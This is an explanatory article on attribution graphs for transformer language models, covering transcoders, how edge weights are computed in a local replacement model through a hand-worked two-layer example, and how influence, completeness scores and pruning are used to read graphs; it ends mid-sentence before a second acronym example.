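# Attribution graphs for transformer language models: how they are computed, how to read them and where they mislead

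## Features, transcoders and the idea of tracing one output

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model produced one output on one prompt. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the research effort to describe the computations inside neural networks in terms people can follow. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out the method in its present form in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

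Given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, continues with "Austin". We can't tell from the answer alone whether the model first identified the state or simply associates Dallas with Austin. In a joint post by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph for this prompt that shows both routes. Units for "Texas" become active, followed by units that promote "Austin", while other paths run directly from Dallas to Austin.

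The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs and error terms for what the features don't capture. A feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and ideally represents something a person can name. The edges estimate how much each node contributes to another. Building the graph therefore requires interpretable units and a way to calculate their effects on each other, and an ordinary language model doesn't directly provide either.

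### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. It begins by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions, where x is the stream at one position:

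x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream without overwriting it. At any depth, the stream equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added, so an analyst can split it into those contributions.

Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and each head has two parts. The QK part determines where the head attends. It computes a score from the vector at the current position and the vector at each earlier one, then turns the scores into weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The OV part determines what the head moves. It multiplies the vector at each attended position by a fixed matrix and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. In the Dallas prompt, a head at the last word might put most of its weight on "Dallas" (QK) and bring information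 about the city's state to the last word (OV). When the attention pattern is fixed, the OV part is linear, so doubling the input doubles the output.

An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The function is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Its outputs are the activations of the layer's neurons. Before an attention or MLP layer reads the stream, a normalisation step divides the vector by a measure of its size. After the last layer, another matrix converts the vector into a logit, or raw score, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns the logits into probabilities.

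Attention patterns, normalisation denominators and the MLP's nonlinear function are the obstacles to tracing. Everything else is addition and multiplication by fixed matrices.

### Why neurons make poor units

MLP neurons, the obvious choice of nodes for a graph, are hard to interpret because a typical neuron in a language model is polysemantic, meaning it responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction that spans many neurons.

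Two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others. The directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), so neither neuron responds to only one concept. A later layer can detect the first concept by projecting onto its direction. The projection gives 1 when the first concept is present alone and −0.5 when either of the others is, and a ReLU removes the negative value. If the first concept occurs together with one of the others, the projection drops to 0.5. The scheme therefore works well only when few concepts are active at once.

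Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) exploit that condition. An SAE is an auxiliary network that expands a vector from the model into a much longer list of feature activations, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the few nonzero ones. The list is often at least 32 times as long as the vector (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*). To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts on which it is most active.

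There is some evidence that this gives better units. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how Pythia-70M, a very small model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. Crowdworkers rated SAE features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on the task, while accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The second comparison overstates the SAEs' advantage, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because some of the nodes were error terms, each a whole vector of whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes the opposing view, and Ameisen and colleagues themselves expect that graphs made from raw neurons would yield useful insights.

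### Transcoders

SAEs describe what the stream contains at one point. They do not explain how an MLP turned one set of features into another, because any path from a feature before the MLP to a feature after it still runs through many neurons. Even for a single neuron that computes ReLU(p + q − 1), no fixed number describes the connection from p to the output, because raising p from 0 to 1 adds 1 if q is 1 and nothing if q is 0.

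Dunefsky and colleagues give a more realistic example. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP helps activate a feature after it. The experiment does not show whether English surnames would also help activate the later feature, or whether the later feature is inactive on some prompts where the Polish surname feature is active.

A transcoder avoids the problem by standing in for the MLP. It is a sparse network that researchers train to predict an MLP layer's output y from its input x through features. Leaving out constant terms:

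a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

ŷ = W_dec a = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each row of W_enc is the encoder vector of one feature. Its dot product with x is the feature's preactivation. JumpReLU passes this number on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero, which gives the activation aᵢ. Each column of W_dec is a decoder vector dᵢ, the direction in which the feature writes. The reconstruction ŷ is thus a sum of a few decoder vectors, each scaled by its feature's activation. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

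loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first term measures the reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. The 2024 papers used this loss with a plain ReLU, which later work replaced with JumpReLU.

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) address the objection that a transcoder only moves the nonlinearity elsewhere. A transcoder's nonlinearity sits inside individual features, which can serve as the nodes of the graph because they are sparse and mostly interpretable. The link between two features at the same position is the dot product of one feature's decoder vector and the other's encoder vector, which stays the same on every prompt. Links through attention also become linear once the analyst holds the attention pattern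 fixed.

The weights alone can reveal something about a transcoder feature. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of one feature in GPT-2 Small by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which pointed to Polish surnames before anyone had looked at an example text. Transcoder features also seem to be no harder to interpret than SAE features. In a blind comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. They did the rating themselves and the samples were small, so the result supports only rough parity.

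### Features that write to many layers

This kind of transcoder is called a per-layer transcoder because its features write only to the output of their own layer. But models often keep or amplify the same information over many layers, and per-layer dictionaries then contain a near-copy of the same feature at each layer. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which two features combine into a third over a few layers. Separate SAEs at each layer would find 13 features, but an ideal description needs only three.

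The features of a cross-layer transcoder read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Layer ℓ's output is then rebuilt from the features of every layer up to ℓ:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Ameisen and colleagues train all layers together. Their loss sums the squared reconstruction errors of all layers and adds a penalty of λ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ) for each feature, where dᵢ is now all the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty barely grows when a feature that is already strongly active becomes stronger. The penalty therefore discourages having many active features more than it discourages having strongly active ones.

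Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter graphs, but with the same number of features they have about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as per-layer ones, where L is the number of layers in the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with two million features for Gemma-2 2B takes about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor, and that training one with five million features for the 9B model takes about 3,844 hours. The five-organisation group found that cross-layer transcoders generally did better on GPT-2 even with the same number of parameters, though per-layer ones were not dramatically worse. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues warned at the outset that a description that skips layers probably differs from the model's own causal mechanism.

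With transcoders for every layer, researchers can build a replacement model by swapping the original model's MLP outputs for transcoder reconstructions. For a single prompt, they use a local replacement model, which adds back the reconstruction errors and freezes attention patterns and normalisation denominators so that it matches the original model exactly on that prompt.

### How the method developed

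Much of this builds on 2021 work by Elhage and colleagues, who separated the QK and OV parts of attention and showed how much of the computation becomes linear once the attention pattern is fixed. In March 2024, Marks and colleagues built graphs from SAE features, using gradients to approximate each feature's effect on the output. They included the SAE errors as separate nodes because these errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. One graph covered prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". Some features detected whether the main subject was singular or plural, and others, which detected the clause boundary, helped move that information to the end of the clause. This graph had 86 nodes and recovered about a fifth of the model's performance.

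Work with transcoders followed within months. In May 2024, Ge and colleagues traced a GPT-2 Small feature that is active inside square brackets. An earlier feature for the opening bracket excites it, mostly through a single attention head, and a feature for the closing bracket suppresses it. They also broke attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features. In June, Dunefsky and colleagues presented transcoders for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

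In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reused the core of Dunefsky and colleagues' calculation. They extended it to cross-layer transcoders, kept the error nodes that Ge and colleagues had discarded, and added a new pruning procedure and an interactive display. Their graphs do not explain how attention patterns form. A companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method in ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

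### Open models and tools

Researchers outside Anthropic could not inspect Haiku, but they could soon apply the method to other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the circuit-tracer library on 29 May 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as Anthropic fellows, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where users can generate and share graphs without writing code. EleutherAI released a separate library, and Goodfire built its own version. These efforts reproduced many of the original findings, according to a joint post co-written by several of the method's inventors.

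The library does not train transcoders, so its use depends on which ones others have published. The package page of *circuit-tracer* for version 0.5.0 listed these in May 2026:

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | yes | yes, with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama-3.2 1B | yes | yes |
| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | yes | none listed |
| GPT-OSS 20B | none listed | yes |
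| Gemma-3, 270M to 27B | yes | none listed |

The last two rows are newer than the list Hanna and colleagues gave in November 2025. They deserve some caution because the package came from a fork of the original repository, and Gemma-3 also needs a backend that the page describes as experimental. Gemma-2 2B is still the easiest model to start with, since it runs on a GPU with 15 GB of memory.

Neuronpedia has begun to cover attention in its graphs. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that users could generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with an additional type of node for attention. For each of these nodes, the site lists the pairs of features that led the node to attend from one position to another.

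## How a direct effect is computed: a small network worked by hand

An edge in an attribution graph gives the direct effect of one node on another, which is the amount the source adds to the target's preactivation or logit without passing through another feature. Researchers calculate it in the local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. The calculation uses only multiplication and addition, and a network with two tokens and two features is enough to show every step.

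### Building the local replacement model

The first step, replacing the MLPs with transcoders, by itself produces a rather poor copy of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested such a copy of an 18-layer research model on prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time. Each transcoder introduces errors into the stream that later transcoders read, and these errors can compound.

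The second step corrects the mistakes for one prompt. Researchers run the original model on it and record, for each layer and position, the difference between the MLP's output y and the transcoder's reconstruction ŷ:

error = y − ŷ

The error vector is the MLP's output minus its reconstruction. Adding this vector back as a constant gives every later layer the same input as in the original model. The correction works only for this prompt, because any other text would need different error vectors.

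In the third step, researchers freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original run, which makes attention and normalisation linear. Some normalisation steps also subtract the vector's mean. That subtraction is already linear, so *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which applies the method to transformers that generate images, leaves it unfrozen.

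Freezing doesn't change any value on the prompt, since the frozen numbers are the ones the model computed for that prompt. It makes a difference only when something else changes. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may differ from it further away.

The whole model is now a large network of features across all layers and token positions, with a fixed weight between each pair. The only remaining nonlinearity is inside each feature.

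### What each node reads and writes

A node can have an output vector, which it adds to the stream, and an input vector, which determines what it picks up from the stream. The four types of node differ in which of these they have.

| Node | Output vector | Input vector |
|---|---|---|
| Token | the token's embedding | none |
| Feature | its decoder vectors, scaled by its activation | its encoder vector |
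| Error | MLP output minus reconstruction, at one layer and position | none |
| Logit | none | the output token's unembedding vector minus the mean unembedding vector |

A token's unembedding vector is the part of the model's final matrix that produces that token's logit. Subtracting the mean removes anything that raises all logits equally and so does not change the probabilities. A graph usually has several logit nodes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, include enough to cover 95% of the next-token probability, up to ten. The *circuit-tracer* library can also start from the difference between two logits, which is useful for studying why a model gave one word a higher probability than another.

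Token and error nodes have no input vector and therefore no incoming edges. This is natural for tokens, because the prompt is given. An error node, however, represents the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder missed. That part also depends on the MLP's input, but the method treats it as a constant, so a graph with large error nodes leaves much of the computation unexplained.

### The example network

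The example network has two layers and a stream with three coordinates, and the prompt has two tokens. Layer 1 is an MLP, and layer 2 is one attention head followed by an MLP. Feature F belongs to the transcoder for layer 1, and feature G belongs to the transcoder for layer 2.

| Node | Position | What it adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Token 2 | 2 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Feature F, activation 2 | 1 | 2 × (1, 0, 0) |
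| Layer-1 error | 1 | (−0.4, 0, 0) |
| Layer-1 error | 2 | (0, 0.2, 0) |
| Feature G, activation 2 | 2 | 2 × (0, 0, 1.5) |
| Layer-2 error | 2 | (0, 0, 1) |

F has the encoder vector (0, 0, 2), so token 1's embedding gives it a preactivation of 2. At position 2, the attention head puts half its weight on position 1 and half on position 2. It adds the average of coordinate 1 at these two positions to coordinate 2 at position 2.

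G has the encoder vector (0, 3, 0). The normalisation step before G divides the stream by 2, and every other normalisation step in the example divides by 1. The transcoder adds a constant bias of −1 to G's preactivation, and G has a JumpReLU threshold of 1. The logit reads coordinate 3 at position 2.

The forward run goes as follows. After layer 1 the stream at position 1 is (0, 0, 1) + (2, 0, 0) + (−0.4, 0, 0) = (1.6, 0, 1). At position 2 it is (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0.2, 0) = (0, 1.2, 0). The head brings over half of the 1.6 at position 1. It gets nothing from position 2, where coordinate 1 is zero. The stream at position 2 becomes (0, 2, 0), and G's preactivation is

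3 × 2 / 2 − 1 = 2

This exceeds the threshold, so G's activation is also 2. G then adds (0, 0, 3) to the stream, the layer-2 error adds (0, 0, 1), and the logit is 4.

### The edge formula

For a source feature s and a target t, Ameisen and colleagues define the edge weight as

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

w(s→t) = sum over layers ℓ, from s's layer up to the one before t's, of d_s(ℓ) · J(ℓ) e_t

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s(ℓ) is the decoder vector it uses to write to layer ℓ's output, and e_t is the target's input vector. J(ℓ) is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that relates the stream at the source's position just after layer ℓ to the stream where the target reads it.

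When software calculates this Jacobian, it applies stop-gradients to the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators, treating them as constants. With everything nonlinear held constant, the remaining function is linear, so its derivatives hold for changes of any size, whereas derivatives normally describe only small changes.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. J maps the target's input vector back to the source's place in the network, which gives the direction a source there must write in to affect the target. The dot product with the decoder vector measures how much the source writes in that direction. In the example, G's encoder vector becomes (0.75, 0, 0) at position 1. F's decoder vector is (1, 0, 0), so the weight from F to G is 0.75. F's activation is 2, so the edge is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5.

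The formula sums over layers because a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers. If a feature in layer 1 affects a feature in layer 4, the edge weight is the sum of what arrives through the layer 1 feature's decoder vectors for layers 1, 2 and 3. Its decoder vector for layer 4 doesn't count, because the target reads the stream before layer 4's MLP writes to it. The total doesn't show which layer contributed most, and positive and negative contributions can cancel. With per-layer transcoders, the sum has one term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that read images as well as text, gives the weight in this simpler form, as the product of the source's decoder vector, the frozen Jacobian and the target's encoder vector.

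Tokens and errors have no activation, so the formula uses their whole output vector in place of a_s d_s.

### The Jacobian as a sum over paths

The Jacobian has a concrete meaning in terms of the model's parts. Between the source and the target, information can take many routes, and J is the sum of all of them:

J = sum over paths p of (product of the steps in p)

Each path carries a vector through one step per layer. At each step, either the vector stays unchanged at its position in the residual stream, or an attention head sends it to another position (or the same one) and multiplies it by the attention weight and the head's OV matrix. The frozen normalisation denominators along the path also divide the result.

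In the example, only one path leads from position 1 to G. The head multiplies coordinate 1 by 0.5 and writes the result to coordinate 2, the normalisation step divides it by 2, and G's encoder multiplies it by 3, so the path multiplies coordinate 1 by 0.75 overall. Two paths lead from position 2 to G. The residual path multiplies coordinate 2 by 3/2. The path through the head multiplies coordinate 1 by 0.75, but it contributes nothing because nothing at position 2 has written to that coordinate. Token 2's edge to G is therefore 1 × 1.5 = 1.5.

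A path can also run through several heads in a row. If the attention weights are 0.5 in the first head and 0.4 in the second, the path's contribution is multiplied by 0.2 and by both OV matrices. The number of paths grows quickly with the number of layers. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each layer, so a path that stays at one position has 13 options per layer, since it can go through any one head or skip them all. That makes 2,197 paths over three layers, and paths through other positions add many more.

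Dunefsky and colleagues originally handled the heads one at a time. To find what an earlier position contributes through one head, they carried the target's encoder vector back through the head's OV matrix, took the dot product of the result with the stream at that position, and multiplied by the attention weight. In the example, position 1 contributes a total of 0.5 × (1.5, 0, 0) · (1.6, 0, 1) = 1.2. Splitting the stream into its parts shows that F adds 1.5 and the error subtracts 0.3. At every step, their algorithm kept only the most important sources and repeated the procedure for them.

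### One backward pass for each target

Backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients when researchers train a network, adds up the contributions of all the paths in a single backward pass from the target, so nobody needs to list them. Hanna and Ameisen describe how to do this with ordinary software. They insert the target's input vector as a gradient at the point where the target reads the stream, and the software carries it back to the beginning of the model. Each source's edge is then the dot product of its output vector with the gradient at the point where the source writes to the stream.

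For G, the pass begins at position 2 with (0, 3, 0), which the frozen denominator turns into (0, 1.5, 0). The residual path keeps this vector as it is. The head adds (0.75, 0, 0) at each of the two positions it attends to. The gradient after layer 1 is therefore (0.75, 0, 0) at position 1 and (0.75, 1.5, 0) at position 2. It stays the same back to the embeddings, because the MLP outputs in between count as constants. This gives all of G's incoming edges:

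| Source | Output vector | Gradient | Edge to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature F | (2, 0, 0) | (0.75, 0, 0) | 1.5 |
| Token 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0.75, 1.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| Layer-1 error, position 1 | (−0.4, 0, 0) | (0.75, 0, 0) | −0.3 |
| Layer-1 error, position 2 | (0, 0.2, 0) | (0.75, 1.5, 0) | 0.3 |
| Token 1 | (0, 0, 1) | (0.75, 0, 0) | 0 |

Token 1 has no direct effect on G, even though F would be inactive without it. Its effect on G runs through F, and a stop-gradient on the MLP outputs blocks that route in the backward pass from G. A separate backward pass from F gives an edge of 2 from token 1 to F. The pass from the logit gives an edge of 3.0 from G and one of 1.0 from the layer-2 error, but likewise none from F. To see that F matters to the output, a reader has to follow the chain from F to G to the logit. Influence, the measure researchers use to rank nodes, includes the effects of such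 chains.

Computing time depends on the number of targets, since one pass finds the edges into a target from every source. In Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders, about a hundred features are active at each token position, so a 20-token prompt would need about 2,000 passes, and the graph can have millions of edges. Researchers therefore often compute edges only into the most influential nodes. Hanna and Ameisen stop at 7,500 features, and each graph takes them from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. Images need more computation because they occupy many more positions. Mazur and colleagues limit themselves to 1,000 passes per graph, which take about 40 minutes on an H100.

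Researchers could already measure a feature's total effect by setting it to zero and running the model again, but this takes one run per feature and doesn't give the edges. Marks and colleagues used gradients through the original nonlinear model, which is faster but only approximate. In the frozen model, the gradient calculation is exact.

### Adding the edges up

A target's preactivation h is the sum of its incoming edges and its bias:

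h_t = b_t + sum over sources s of A(s→t)

For G this gives −1 + 1.5 + 1.5 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.0, as in the forward run. The logit has no bias, and its edges add up to 3.0 + 1.0 = 4.0.

Ameisen and colleagues print this sum with w where their own definition requires A. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) omits the source's activation from its edge formula. Using F's weight of 0.75 instead of its contribution of 1.5 would give G a preactivation of 1.25.

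In a real model, the bias also includes more than the target's own bias. Transcoders can have decoder biases, which reach later features through the residual stream, and attention layers can have constant terms too. Mazur and colleagues combine all of these into a single constant for each target and leave it out of the graph, so the edges shown for G add up to 3.0 although its preactivation is 2.0.

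The sum is exact only for the complete graph. When researchers drop small edges to make the graph readable, they leave a remainder, and Mazur and colleagues use its size to judge how complete the graph still is.

Summing nodes can also hide contributions that cancel. The two layer-1 errors contribute −0.3 and +0.3 to G, each a fifth the size of F's contribution, but their sum is zero. Mazur and colleagues merge each layer's error nodes across positions to shrink their graphs, and they warn that merging can hide such cancellations. In this example, the merged error node's edge to G would be zero, so the node would look irrelevant to G.

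These direct effects decompose the feature's preactivation rather than its activation, because the activation is zero for every preactivation below the threshold and a sum of contributions can't reproduce that. Mazur and colleagues add a practical reason, which is that the preactivation of an inactive feature still shows which sources suppressed it and which came close to activating it.

### Why an edge is not the effect of an ablation

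Ablating F, which means setting its activation to zero, lowers G's activation by 2.0, although the edge from F to G is 1.5. The ablation reduces G's preactivation by 1.5, from 2.0 to 0.5. This is below G's threshold of 1, so G switches off and its activation falls from 2.0 to zero.

Removing token 2's direct contribution of 1.5 also reduces G's activation from 2.0 to 0. The two ablation effects add up to 4.0, twice G's activation, because G needs both sources and removing either one eliminates the whole activation. The edges divide the preactivation among the sources, so nothing is counted twice. They describe how a value arose on this prompt, while an ablation shows what would happen without one of its sources.

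The difference is larger for nodes further apart. F has no edge to the logit, yet ablating it switches off G and lowers the logit by 3.0, from 4.0 to 1.0. Multiplying the weights along the chain predicts a fall of only 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, again because the weights don't account for the threshold.

Holding all other features at their original values during an intervention separates direct from indirect effects. In the example, ablating F while G stays at 2 would leave the logit unchanged. Hanna and Ameisen made this comparison in Qwen-3 models, with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. Ablating features for the coming word made the correct article less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, mainly where the article was "an". With the other features held fixed, ablation lowered the article's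 likelihood less, and amplification lowered it about as often as it raised it. The features for the coming word therefore acted partly through other features.

### What freezing assumes

Doubling F's activation from 2 to 4 adds another 1.5 to G's preactivation and brings it to 3.5, provided that the head's attention weight stays at 0.5. In the original model it might not. F may write something that makes position 1 a better match for what the head is looking for. If the weight on position 1 rises to 0.7, F contributes 4 × 0.7 × 1.5 = 4.2, and the error at position 1 grows from −0.3 to −0.42. G's preactivation is then

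−1 + 4.2 + 1.5 − 0.42 + 0.3 = 4.58

F affects G here through both what the head carries over and how strongly it attends. The edge covers only the first effect. Explaining the second requires a separate analysis of the head's QK part.

Freezing the denominator can matter just as much. Suppose G's denominator is the length of the stream vector, which is 2 for (0, 2, 0). After the doubling, with attention still frozen, the stream is (0, 3, 0), whose length is 3. If the model recalculates the denominator, G's preactivation is 3 × 3 / 3 − 1 = 2.0, so doubling F has no effect. This case is extreme because the stream has only one nonzero coordinate, so dividing by the length cancels any change in its size. In a real stream with thousands of coordinates, one feature usually changes the length much less.

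| Change to F | G's preactivation | G's activation | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Ablated | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Doubled, everything else frozen | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.25 |
| Doubled, attention weight rises to 0.7 | 4.58 | 4.58 | 7.87 |
| Doubled, denominator recalculated | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The first row describes what happened on the prompt, and the edges account for it exactly. The other rows are predictions of what would happen if F changed, and each depends on what else the researcher allows to change with it.

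They also depend on the error vectors. The layer-2 error is fixed at (0, 0, 1) in all five rows, but the original model's MLP computes its entire output from the changed input, with no separate error term. With F ablated, that MLP might write more or less to coordinate 3 than the error vector alone does, in which case the logit would differ from 1.0.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses transcoders with a Top-k activation function, which keeps the k features with the highest preactivations and sets the rest to zero. Its derivation of linear edges therefore holds only for the set of features selected on the given input. With JumpReLU, G switches off only if its own preactivation falls to the threshold or below. A Top-k feature can also switch off when another feature displaces it from the top k, even if all its incoming edges stay the same.

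Experiments don't automatically expose these assumptions. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns at their original values when they intervene on features, so their results can't show a change like the rise from 0.5 to 0.7. They also note that a test of a single edge is almost bound to succeed under these conditions. F's direct effect on G follows from fixed weights, so turning F down will lower G's preactivation whether or not the graph describes the model well. In the example, measuring the logit is more informative because its response depends on what layer 2's real MLP does when F is removed.

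## Reading a graph: how a model completes an acronym

An 18-layer research model at Anthropic completes the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model has to construct the acronym from the words in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use this prompt to show how they read an attribution graph.

Nobody can read a raw graph with millions of edges, so researchers first rank the nodes by their influence on the output and remove the least influential ones. They then label the remaining features and group those that play the same role.

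### Ranking nodes by influence

In the network from the worked example, feature F affects the logit only through G, so a useful ranking has to count indirect paths as well as direct edges. Influence counts both, because it is a node's unsigned share of the output, summed over all paths through the graph.

Researchers calculate it by dividing the absolute value of each edge weight by the sum of the absolute weights of all edges into the same target. G's incoming edges have absolute weights of 1.5, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 3.6, so F provides 1.5 / 3.6 = 0.417 of G's input. The sum excludes G's bias of −1, which has no node.

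These shares fill a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A itself contains the one-step paths. A² contains the two-step paths, whose strength is the product of the shares along the way, and higher powers contain longer ones. Their sum gives the influence of every node on every other:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. The series ends after a finite number of terms because edges only run forward through the model. If the graph has several logit nodes, a node's influence on the output is the average of its entries in the logit nodes' rows, weighted by each token's probability. For example, if a node has an influence of 0.5 on a token with probability 0.6 and 0.1 on a token with probability 0.2, its overall influence is (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.4.

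The worked network has only one logit:

| Node | Share of its target's input | Influence on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature G | 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75 of the logit | 0.75 |
| Layer-2 error | 1.0 / 4.0 = 0.25 of the logit | 0.25 |
| Feature F | 1.5 / 3.6 = 0.417 of G | 0.417 × 0.75 = 0.3125 |
| Token 2 | 1.5 / 3.6 = 0.417 of G | 0.3125 |
| Layer-1 error, position 1 | 0.3 / 3.6 = 0.083 of G | 0.0625 |
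| Layer-1 error, position 2 | 0.3 / 3.6 = 0.083 of G | 0.0625 |
| Token 1 | 2.0 / 2.0 = 1 of F | 1 × 0.3125 = 0.3125 |

Token 1 has as much influence as F because all of F's input comes from token 1. The column adds up to more than 1 because every node along a path gets credit for that path. The influences of the tokens and errors, where all paths begin, add up to 1.

Implementations should follow the written definition in Ameisen and colleagues, not their pseudocode, which multiplies B by the logit probabilities on the wrong side for a matrix with targets in rows. Logits have no outgoing edges, so the pseudocode as written would give every node an influence of zero.

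Taking absolute values hides cancellation. The two layer-1 errors cancel exactly at G, but together they have an influence of 0.125. A node's rank also doesn't show whether it raised or lowered the output. Researchers can instead set negative weights to zero, which in the example raises F's influence from 0.31 to 0.34. But a node that only suppresses others would then have no influence.

There is reasonable evidence that influence identifies the features that matter. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by the direct edge to the logit and then the feature's activation. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one was 0.72. Both tests ignore the direction of the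 change, so the objection about cancellation still stands. Readers can use influence to decide which nodes to look at, but they need the signed edges to work out what those nodes do.

### Scoring how much the features explain

Every path traced back from the logit ends at a prompt token or at an error node. The replacement score is the tokens' share of the influence from these starting points:

replacement score = token influence / (token influence + error influence)

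In the worked network this is 0.625 / (0.625 + 0.375) = 0.625. The remaining 37.5% begins at error nodes, which have no explanation.

The completeness score considers one step at a time. For each node that has inputs, it takes the share that comes from features and tokens, and then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence. The share is 0.75 for the logit, 0.833 for G and 1 for F. Counting the logit's own weight as 1, the score is

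(1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.833 + 0.3125 × 1) / (1 + 0.75 + 0.3125) = 0.82

The replacement score is stricter because errors accumulate along a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from features and tokens, 64% of the influence remains on explained paths after two steps and 41% after four.

This difference appears in graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone". With cross-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness is 0.78, but replacement falls to 0.37. Longer paths probably explain much of the gap. On another prompt, the average path from token to logit had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones.

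Both scores describe the local replacement model. A high score means that most of that model's calculation runs through features, but the original model may still calculate the answer differently.

### Pruning

Pruning removes nodes first, then edges. To prune nodes, researchers rank them by influence and keep the top ones as long as their combined share of the total stays within a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the worked network would keep G, F and the two tokens, which account for 82% of all influence. Adding the layer-2 error would bring the total to 94%, so pruning would remove it.

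To prune edges, Ameisen and colleagues score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by that node's influence on the output. An edge that provides most of the input to an unimportant node therefore gets a low score. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. They say they chose the thresholds by hand to balance readability against the loss of important paths.

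Pruning can't improve a graph's scores by removing nodes, because whatever is removed counts as error. Lindsey and colleagues add each removed feature's output to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. If F is pruned from the worked network, the layer-1 error at position 1 contributes −0.3 + 1.5 = 1.2 to G. Token 1 loses its only path to the logit, and the replacement score drops from 0.625 to 0.375. Cancellation again affects the result, since the score would have been 0.31 if F's 1.5 and the error's −0.3 had stayed separate.

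Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off with a second acronym, in which the model completes "The International Advanced Security Group (IA" with "SG":

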